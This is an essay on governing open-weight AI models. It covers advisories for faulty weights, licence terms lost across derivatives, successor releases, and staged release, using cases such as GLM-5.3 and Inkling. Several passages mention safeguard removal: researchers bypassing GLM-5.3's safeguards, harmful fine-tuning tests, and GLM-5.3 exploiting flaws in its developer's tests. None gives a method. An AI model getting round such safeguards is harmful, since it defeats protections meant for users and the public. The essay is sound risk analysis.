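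Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of what happened after FDA warnings. *FDA Messages Not Always Received* reports that some warnings had a strong and immediate effect, but many had little or none. When the FDA advised doctors to test patients more often, prescriptions generally fell, but testing rose only modestly and briefly. Repeated warnings had larger but slower effects, and they did more to stop doctors from starting new patients on a drug than to take existing patients off it. Some warnings also reduced use among patients who were not at risk, according to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency.

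Later research is no more encouraging. Morrow, Mintzes, Souverein and colleagues (2022) studied warnings from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*. Use of the drugs fell by an average of about 6% over 11 months, but the change varied widely between warnings. A review by de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications*, found that letters to doctors also have a mixed record.

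Even these modest effects may be overstated. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that many studies only compare prescribing before and after a warning, and this method attributes to the warning any decline that had already begun. Australian doctors, for example, were already prescribing less of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone before their regulator warned about heart disease in December 2007. *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia* suggests they had read the medical literature and foreign warnings. Use of a related drug, pioglitazone, rose over the same period, and regulators later warned that it might cause bladder cancer.

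The wording of a warning seems to matter. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares British warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. The evidence that prescribing fell in response is much stronger for the 2004 warning. This fits earlier findings that warnings work better when they clearly state what doctors should do, though two warnings are too few to prove it. American Medical News (2012) reports that the FDA has had most success with clear, consistently repeated messages. One doctor it quotes wanted the agency to copy drug companies' marketing by finding the doctors who prescribe a drug most and writing to them directly.

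A warning can also do harm. The FDA meant its antidepressant warnings to make doctors monitor young patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviews the eleven most rigorous studies of those warnings. Only one study measured monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40% and antidepressant use by 20 to 50%, according to The Hospitalist, and poisonings and suicides then rose. These studies follow whole populations over time, so they cannot rule out other causes of the deaths.

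*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* raises a similar worry about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Its use fell by 38% after FDA warnings among patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and some of them may have gone on smoking as a result. *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn and colleagues, 2020) pooled seven studies of health outcomes. The outcomes the warnings were meant to prevent fell by an average of 10%, while unintended ones rose by 7%. The two figures cover different events, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net benefit.

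AI developers should expect an advisory to reach only some users and to change the behaviour of even fewer. A vague advisory could also make things worse, for example by scaring users away from a well-tested model and towards an obscure derivative.

### How software warnings reach users

Software developers can warn each other in a way that relies much less on anyone reading a letter. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over computers. A public catalogue of security flaws listed it as CVE-2021-44228, along with the affected versions. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

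Many companies keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in their software. An automated scanner compares the inventory with the catalogue and alerts the company to any affected version, even if its programmers have never heard of the component. The programmers can then install the corrected version. The first correction to Log4j was incomplete, and a second followed within days under the same system. Some organisations still kept using the faulty versions for years, because a scanner cannot force anyone to update.

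Weights lack much of this, starting with reliable identifiers. A model's page on Hugging Face can keep its name while the files on it change, and two files with similar names may behave differently. A hash avoids this confusion, but a scanner that looks for one hash will miss every derivative. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of poor naming and version records, and notes that bills of materials for AI have been proposed but not yet widely adopted.

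Whoever sends a warning also needs a list of derivatives. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Only about three in ten in each group traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The true share may be lower, because the researchers invited over 2,500 people and those who replied were probably more interested than most. Software builders need to know a model's base to tell that a warning about the base applies, but only a quarter of them considered this information critical when choosing a model, compared with almost half of the publishers.

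A rough list of a model's descendants is possible. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, wrote a program that looks for parents in the labels and descriptions of Hugging Face models. It found over a million links between models. Measured against another AI model's classifications of a sample, about 94% of the program's links were correct, and it found about 94% of the links it should have. It did worse on models with no parent, wrongly assigning one to nearly a third of them. That error rate would be a serious flaw in a court case, but it matters little for a mailing list because an unnecessary warning takes up only a few minutes of the recipient's time. The program can't find parents that uploaders hide. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes a standard way of documenting a model's ancestry, which would help with uploaders who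 are willing to disclose it.

Severity is harder to score for a model than for Log4j. A software severity score reflects how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage would follow. A model that gets medicine doses wrong is dangerous in a pharmacy app but harmless in a tool that translates computer code. An advisory could give separate scores for a few common uses, and companies building applications would have to decide which score applied to them.

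A software advisory usually points to a tested fix. A developer can test a corrected model, but nothing ensures that anyone tests its derivatives before people use them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds the same gap in safety evaluations generally.

### What happens to conditions of use in derivatives

Xu and colleagues also measured how well safety information carries over to derivative models, looking at the restrictions some developers attach to a model's licence, such as a ban on using it for malware or surveillance. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities automatically, but the restrictions appear on its page only if its maker adds them.

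The researchers examined 2.1 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants, counting each round of modification as one step. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share after *h* steps ≈ 2^(−*h*/1.31)

This gives about 35% after two steps and 12% after four. The formula describes the overall trend, and individual model families differ.

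Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public pages whether any restriction applied to a model. Outsiders could tell for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some points between two and four steps, but fell to 9% by the seventh step, which the researchers call the "governance horizon". A restriction may still be legally binding beyond that step, but outsiders usually can't find it.

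The loss in the first few steps, where Xu and colleagues find the most models, matters more than the horizon. If makers of close derivatives often omit the licence terms, they will probably also omit a safety warning, especially one issued after they published their models.

This problem is less severe for software packages. Xu and colleagues traced licences through PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They started from packages with a strict licence and scored later licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. These scores measure something different from the share of models with a visible restriction, so only the shape of the decline is comparable. The researchers attribute the difference to how packages refer to each other. A Python package lists the packages it needs in machine-readable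 form, so a program can follow the chain back.

Hugging Face could do something similar by requiring uploaders to declare a licence. In a simulation, Xu and colleagues found that if the rule resolved 75% of the missing licences, the horizon would move from seven steps to about 20 on average, though the result ranged from eight to more than 30. Copying the parent's licence would have no effect until the platform had dealt with more than half of the cases, partly because the original model in many families has no licence to copy.

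When a developer issues a safety advisory about a model, Hugging Face could show it on the page of every known derivative, with a note that nobody has yet tested the derivative for the fault. This option is simpler and needs no cooperation from uploaders. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also focuses on measures that developers and platforms can adopt themselves, but notes that these cannot eliminate every risk. For instance, a notice on a web page will not reach someone who downloaded the model a year ago and never returned to the page. Programs that run models could check for advisories whenever the user is online and compare them with the hashes of the files on the machine. If they downloaded the full list of advisories, nobody would learn which models the user had.

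### An advisory for an invented fault

Suppose the model in the earlier overdose case was Heron and investigators traced the tenfold dose to its compressed version. An advisory might look like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HERON-2026-003, second revision |
| Fault | Compressed Heron 1.0 sometimes gives doses of liquid medicine that are ten times too high. |
| Affected | The compressed file whose hash appears below, and 14 derivatives made from it (list attached). |
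| Not affected | Uncompressed Heron 1.0: no tenfold error in 3,000 trials. |
| Unknown | All other derivatives of Heron 1.0. |
| Severity | Critical in any product that people ask about medicines. Low in programming or translation tools. |
| What to do today | Stop the model answering questions about doses, and refer users to a pharmacist. |
| Permanent fix | Replace the file with compressed Heron 1.1: no tenfold error in 3,000 trials. |
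| How to test a derivative | Ask the 300 attached questions ten times each. Report any tenfold dose to the address below. |
| If someone took a wrong dose | Call a poison centre or emergency services now. |

In line with the drug evidence, this advisory states what to do, and it separates what a company can do within the hour from what may take a week. It includes test questions so that people who made derivatives can test them, since the developer can't test every one. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 1 in 1,000 on these questions. Other questions might still trigger the fault, which is one reason to keep revising the advisory as reports come in.

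The developer should send the advisory first to the companies that run Heron for the most people, much as the doctor in American Medical News wanted the FDA to write to the heaviest prescribers. One host that replaces the file can protect a million users who will never read the advisory. An independent safety body could also sign it, since users may distrust a company's account of its own product, as the Danish doctors did.

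An advisory about misuse needs different contents. If Heron 1.0 were unusually good at writing ransomware, a public notice with the version number and test questions would advertise it. People looked for WizardLM-2 because they presumed it was toxic. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details once a fix is ready. A model developer could also warn large hosts privately, but publishing the details would be unsafe even after a fix, because anyone could keep running the old file. The public version would do more good if it described the attacks to expect for likely victims such as hospitals, which don't need the prompts that produce them.

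### What a new version repairs

A successor release can remove the cause of a fault instead of asking users to work around it. The developer can correct errors in the training data, train the model on more examples of good answers or compress it more carefully. It can also train a new model from scratch on data without dangerous material. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to teach them dangerous skills far better than models whose developers tried to suppress those skills afterwards, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. But users can still supply the missing information, for example by letting the model search documents that contain it.

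A successor release does not fix derivatives of the old version. A derivative consists of the old weights plus the changes made by fine-tuning, so it still has the original fault after the developer publishes new weights. Its maker can repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, but this requires the original data, some money and the willingness to do it, and many derivatives are hobby projects that nobody maintains.

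If the new version is only a light revision of the old one, there may be a short cut. The developer can publish the difference, W₂ − W₁, as a patch, and the derivative's maker can add it:

(W₁ + D) + (W₂ − W₁) = W₂ + D

The resulting model may not work, even though the sum can always be computed. The fine-tuning in D may have strengthened the behaviour that the revision removed, so somebody still has to test the model. If the developer trained the successor from scratch, its weights do not correspond to the old ones and the sum is meaningless.

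People who use the original also have reasons to stay with it. Programmers often set their product to load one exact version of a model, so that an update can't change its behaviour without warning. A hospital that spent three months testing an app with Heron 1.0 would have to repeat much of that work for 1.1. Its staff may also have written instructions that suit the old model's behaviour. If a fault affects only dosing questions, a company whose product never deals with medicines may sensibly decide not to switch. Other people prefer the old version, sometimes because of what the developer calls a fault.

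Delay causes harm even when nearly everyone eventually switches. In the earlier example, the compressed model gave about 400 dangerous answers a month. Suppose half of its remaining use moves to the corrected version every six months. The old version will then give about 400 × 6/ln 2, or roughly 3,500, more dangerous answers before its use ends. If a good advisory shortens the halving time to two months, the total falls to about 1,200. But if a tenth of its use never moves, the old version will keep giving 40 dangerous answers a month indefinitely.

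Data on this kind of switching are poor. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that raw counts on Hugging Face show a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, but automated software accounts for many of them. The study's main analysis excludes downloads of models more than a year old, which removes most of the evidence about who keeps using older models. Download counts also don't show whether users who downloaded the new version deleted the old one.

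### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor

Users can be very reluctant to give up an old version of a model, as the Stable Diffusion image models show. Runway, an American company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022. A month later the British company Stability AI released version 2, after using a much stricter filter to remove sexual images from the training data.

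Many users disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter used to remove sexual images from its training data had also removed many innocent pictures of people, and Stability AI loosened it in version 2.1 two weeks later. Version 2 also used a different component to interpret prompts, so it responded poorly to many of the artists' names that people were used to typing. Add-ons made for version 1.5 did not work with it. Some users certainly stayed with 1.5 to make sexual images, but others wanted to keep their add-ons or got better pictures from it. A successor that fixes a safety problem but is worse at ordinary tasks gives even well-behaved users a reason not to switch.

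Runway deleted its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after publishing it. Programs that loaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address. The deletion could have been a good time to move people to a newer model, but other users had already uploaded copies of 1.5, and it was easier to point a program to one of those.

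*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives an idea of how much people used those copies. Among models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, one copy of 1.5 received 2.4% of downloads and another, labelled an archive, received 1.1%. Together they received more than DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese language model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, which ranked first with 2.8%. The two copies count as new only because their uploaders created the pages after Runway had left.

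Some of these downloads must come from automated software. The figures end in August 2025, so they don't cover any later decline, and they exclude the many derivatives of 1.5. But they are strong evidence that 1.5 was still among the most downloaded open models in the world almost three years after a more strictly filtered version came out and a year after the official copy disappeared.

### OxyContin: a replacement that removed the original

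Unlike Stability AI, Purdue Pharma was able to largely replace the old version of its product, the painkiller OxyContin, with a new one. OxyContin tablets released a strong opioid slowly, but people who misused them crushed them to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 Purdue introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve and stopped supplying the old one. Within months, most of the OxyContin that pharmacies had to sell was the new version.

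In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) examined what users did next by comparing American states where many people had misused OxyContin before the change with states where few had. If the new tablets pushed people towards other drugs, the effect should be greatest where misuse had been most common. Heroin deaths did rise most in those states, and the researchers conclude that the change was largely responsible for the heroin epidemic that followed. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported less evidence of a fall in opioid deaths overall.

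Powell and Pacula report in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* that the illegal market grew and changed in the years after the reformulation, and that the states most exposed to the new tablets later had disproportionate increases in deaths from synthetic opioids. A comparison between states cannot exclude every other explanation, but William Evans and colleagues also found, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, that substitutes can easily undo the benefits of such a reformulation.

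The American Economic Association quotes Alpert's qualification that even if existing users moved to heroin in the short run, the new tablets might stop other people from starting to misuse opioids. Similarly, the drug warnings that Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed affected new patients more than existing ones.

Opioids are addictive, and heroin was more dangerous than the tablets it replaced, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers for AI models. The comparison is still useful because OxyContin was the easier case. Purdue could withdraw the old product, yet many people who wanted its effects switched to a different drug, even though they had to find a new dealer and take new risks. Someone who wants what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can do doesn't need a substitute, because the old weights are still available. A successor release alone will therefore do very little about deliberate misuse,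 however well the developer has repaired the model.

Removing the old version as well would add some inconvenience, but if that version is capable and has reasonable safeguards, some of its users may turn to a derivative without any. A good successor makes this less likely because it gives people with ordinary purposes a better alternative. The developer should have the successor ready before removing the old version, and it should run in the same programs and do the same work at least as well.

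New users are the easiest to move to a corrected version, since they have no add-ons to lose and no tests to repeat. The developer can make that version the one that appears in searches and that programs load by default. It can keep the old version available to researchers behind a form that explains the fault. Stability AI could do none of this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because Runway owned the page that most people used.

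## Whether weights that cannot be recalled need stronger evidence before release

A developer that publishes faulty weights can warn people and offer a better version, but it cannot take the old one back. Many people conclude that developers should need stronger evidence before publishing weights than before other kinds of release. Their argument has four steps:

1. Regulators approve new drugs while still uncertain about them, partly because later monitoring and withdrawal limit the damage if they are wrong.
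2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. The same uncertainty therefore costs more with open weights.
4. So developers should have stronger evidence of safety before they publish.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more. Most people accept that released weights cannot be recalled, but they disagree about how serious this is and whether more testing is the right response.

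### How much the uncertainty costs

A simple formula gives the expected harm from faults that testing missed:

expected harm = *p* × *h* × (*t* + (1 − *r*) × *L*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a serious fault, *h* is the harm the fault causes each month, and *t* is the number of months before anyone detects it. *L* is the number of months people would keep using the model after detection, and *r* is the share of the harm in those months that remedies prevent.

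Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of a serious fault, which would injure ten people a month and take six months to detect, and that people would use the model for another 30 months after that. If remedies prevent 90% of the later harm, as they might for a hosted model, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × (6 + 3), or 4.5 injuries. If they prevent only 30%, as they might for open weights, it is 0.05 × 10 × (6 + 21), or 13.5 injuries.

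| Later use of the model | Remedies prevent 90% | Remedies prevent 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 4.5 injuries | 13.5 injuries |
| 6 months | 3.3 injuries | 5.1 injuries |

To bring 13.5 back down to 4.5 by testing alone, the developer would need extra tests that caught two-thirds of the remaining serious faults, reducing the chance of a missed fault from 5% to about 1.7%. If people soon stopped using the model, catching about a third would be enough.

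It may be hard to know when tests have achieved this. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If developers had to prove safety, they could never publish anything. But the argument only requires a lower chance of a serious fault, and developers lower that chance whenever they find a fault through testing and repair it.

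Besides testing more, a developer could gate downloads, which would give it a list of people to warn. If gating raised the share of harm prevented from 30% to 50%, the expected harm would fall from 13.5 injuries to 10.5.

### Three objections to the comparison with drugs

The comparison may overstate how well drug regulators limit harm after approval, since they often act late and in only some countries. If drug remedies prevented only 60% of later harm, the expected harm in the example would be 9 injuries, which halves the gap between drugs and open weights. A gap remains, though, and poor withdrawal is also a reason to require better evidence about drugs, as Congress did after thalidomide.

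Newer models may also displace a faulty one before it does much more damage. The second row of the table shows how much this could help. AI models improve so quickly that many people will switch within months, even if nobody warns them about the fault. But some models stay in use much longer, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did, and a developer can't be sure in advance how long its model will last.

Defenders of open weights argue that outside researchers will find faults sooner if they can examine the weights. If they find a fault after two months instead of six, and people use the model for another 30 months, the expected harm falls from 13.5 to 11.5 injuries, still far above the hosted model's 4.5. If people use it for only another six months, the expected harm falls to 3.1 injuries, slightly below the hosted model's 3.3. Outside scrutiny can therefore make up for the loss of recall if people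 soon move on to another model. It must also make up for the difficulty of learning about accidents on machines that no company can monitor.

### When a similar model is already available

A developer may reply that criminals could do the same harm with a model they already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the additional harm from open models their marginal risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that people should judge openness by marginal risk. If nine-tenths of the harm in the example would have happened anyway, the release adds only 1.35 injuries, and the case for extra testing is much weaker.

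Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk in six steps. They name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the defences that exist without them, look for evidence that open models increase the risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found only one complete analysis.

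They tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models. The second judgement is now out of date, because GLM-5.3 can build working attacks by itself.

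Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal risk method does not weigh benefits or cover risks that nobody has thought of. The second limit is important here because withdrawal is most valuable for unforeseen problems. If five available models can already help write ransomware, a sixth with the same ability adds little risk. But comparing it with the other five would not show whether it gives medicine doses that are ten times too high. Marginal risk is therefore a better answer to worries about known misuse than to worries about unforeseen accidents.

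Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* shows how a developer uses the comparison. The American company published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. It tested them itself, had four outside organisations look for dangerous behaviour, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions were no more dangerous than other open-weight models on its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

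This is sensible for one release, but each new model then becomes part of the comparison for the next. If every release is 5% more dangerous than the one before, each will seem to add little danger, yet after 20 releases the danger will be about 2.7 times its starting level. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. One developer can do little about it, because holding back its own model does not remove the others. A regulator that sets rules for all developers could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of two years earlier.

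### Who loses from a delay

In the example, 95% of models have no serious fault. Holding those back for more tests deprives people of benefits such as keeping medical records on their own machines or adapting a model to a language that large companies neglect.

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model or use a foreign one. In Commey's illustrative figures, such attackers need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders, so immediate release would add more to the defenders' abilities than to these attackers'. It would help casual attackers most, because they have little chance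 of finding a substitute.

Commey uses these ideas to compare keeping the model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before open release, releasing the weights immediately with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. The open policies receive a penalty because nobody can reverse them. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6%, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, developer control in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%.

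These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Control won in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed that range and in 32.3% when he widened it. The model still shows that other considerations can outweigh irreversibility, but nobody has measured several of the quantities that determine whether they do, including how quickly small organisations turn access to a model into working defences.

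### Conditional approval of drugs

Drug regulators face a similar conflict when seriously ill patients have no good treatment and the evidence for a new drug is incomplete. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in further trials. The European Union has a similar conditional authorisation, which lasts one year at a time and requires the company to supply the missing data.

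These conditions do not guarantee quick action. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results from a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that it did not work, but the agency did not withdraw approval until April 2023. The FDA could still end the supply once it decided to.

If a developer published weights on condition that it complete further tests, a regulator could fine it for not completing them, but could not stop people using the copies they already had if the results were bad. Any period of conditional approval for open weights therefore has to come before publication, while people use the model on servers the developer controls. Providing this period is the main purpose of staged release.

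### GLM-5.3 and its two extra weeks

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. The company built it by training GLM-5.2 further, and according to its Hugging Face page, the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. Axios reported that on 14 August Z.AI announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, and customers could use a hosted version before the weights came out. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, Z.AI released the weights on 28 August.

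eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI works with Z.AI, but Z.AI's delay stands out among the releases whose dates Commey compares. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing it. In 2019, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it.

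In two weeks, testers can measure what a model can do, try common ways around its safeguards and find frequent faults. The developer can also learn of unexpected uses from customers' requests.

Rare and slow harms are much less likely to appear during a two-week stage. If serious faults came to light evenly over six months of use, that stage would reveal about 8% of them. Trusted partners are also unrepresentative of users in general, like the healthy patients in a drug trial. Criminals who know that the weights will be available in two weeks have little reason to use the monitored version first and reveal their plans to the developer.

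Nor is two weeks long for defenders to prepare. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, a two-week head start gives a chance of about 9%, and a full year gives about 70%. Defenders who already have a team waiting could do much better.

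Z.AI's page for the model lists many benchmark scores but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay changed anything. A month later, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards with techniques simple enough that testers should have been able to find them in two weeks. Z.AI's testers may have missed the weakness, or the company may have decided that it mattered little because anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. The licence adds few checks after release. According to IT Home, it requires a security review only from organisations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service.

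Z.AI's timetable also differs from conditional drug approval. A conditional authorisation in Europe expires unless the regulator renews it. Z.AI announced a two-week delay at the start, so publication was expected unless the company changed its mind. A test period is much more useful if the developer states beforehand which results would stop the release.

### A longer path to open weights

Thinking Machines proposes a more gradual approach, in which a developer moves to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. The developer might first give defenders access so they can repair their systems. It could then let approved users fine-tune the model on its servers, let safety researchers examine the weights under controlled conditions, and offer the public a monitored service. Thinking Machines says these stages need not end in the release of the weights.

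Letting other people fine-tune the model on the developer's servers is especially informative because it shows how the model behaves after they have changed it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this as a trial stage would usually want to accept even harmful training data, to observe realistic misuse. The developer could still close an account or end the trial if the results were alarming.

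If such trials revealed half of the serious faults while the developer could still act, the 13.5 expected injuries in the earlier example would fall to about 9, assuming those faults did no more harm than they would in a hosted model. The other half of the faults would appear only in later derivatives or in unmonitored use.

Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready. It moved fairly quickly with Inkling. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) wrote on 16 July that the company was holding back the weights of Inkling-Small until it finished testing. Both models were out by the end of the month. He also found Inkling's documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

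### What developers disclose

Drug companies must give regulators their trial results, but open-weight developers mostly choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded language-model families released in 2025, one from each organisation, along with several image and video models that people often use for deepfakes. They found no mention of staged deployment or methods for tracing a model's origin. Six of the ten language-model developers mentioned removing harmful training data, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after being deliberately fine-tuned for harm.

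Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have taken precautions without describing them. The survey is from October 2025, and disclosure has since improved in places. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the survey's five kinds of safeguard, but the following year the company publicly explained why it had delayed GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines also published its conclusions from harmful fine-tuning. Developers who want others to trust a release could also publish the results of each stage, including any faults they found and what they did about them.

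### Where companies and governments stand

In a framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues sort models into three risk zones. A green model is safe enough for full release even after likely modifications, such as the removal of its safeguards. A yellow model needs extra protection, such as staged release or access limited to approved researchers. A red model crosses a line, such as posing a serious biological or cyber danger, and its developer should suspend the release. If a model turns red after publication, the developer has to rely on platforms and other companies to limit the damage.

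The framework accepts the argument from irreversibility. It calls for lower danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, and for developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do. But it leaves the final classification to overall judgement and does not specify what evidence should move a yellow model to full release. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, though it is a product of one of the framework's own authors. Özcan and colleagues also want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of each case.

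In China, a national standards committee, TC260, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues call it version 2.0 in their text but list version 3.0, from September 2026, in their bibliography. By their account, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. These measures mostly inform the people who download a model, and do not by themselves require developers to meet a standard of evidence before release.

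Others would rather see models released quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that all users benefit when laboratories compete and publish their weights, and suggests that fears may exceed the real threat. In July 2026, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 test tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. But GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting flaws in Z.AI's own tests. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells competing hosted models, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with such skills would make attacks a much greater threat.

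American policy has mostly encouraged open weights. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports them, according to Commey, while separate export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips. Those controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. After Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Zhang notes that American and British government bodies have recognised that limiting publication of the most advanced weights is one of the strongest available safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to impose such limits.

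The American government also has reasons to want models that nobody can recall. Under a national-security memorandum of June 2026, which Commey describes, agencies must make sure that no vendor can disable or substantially change the AI systems they depend on. An agency that runs open weights on its own machines cannot lose access overnight the way Anthropic's customers did that month, when the government restricted two of the company's models.
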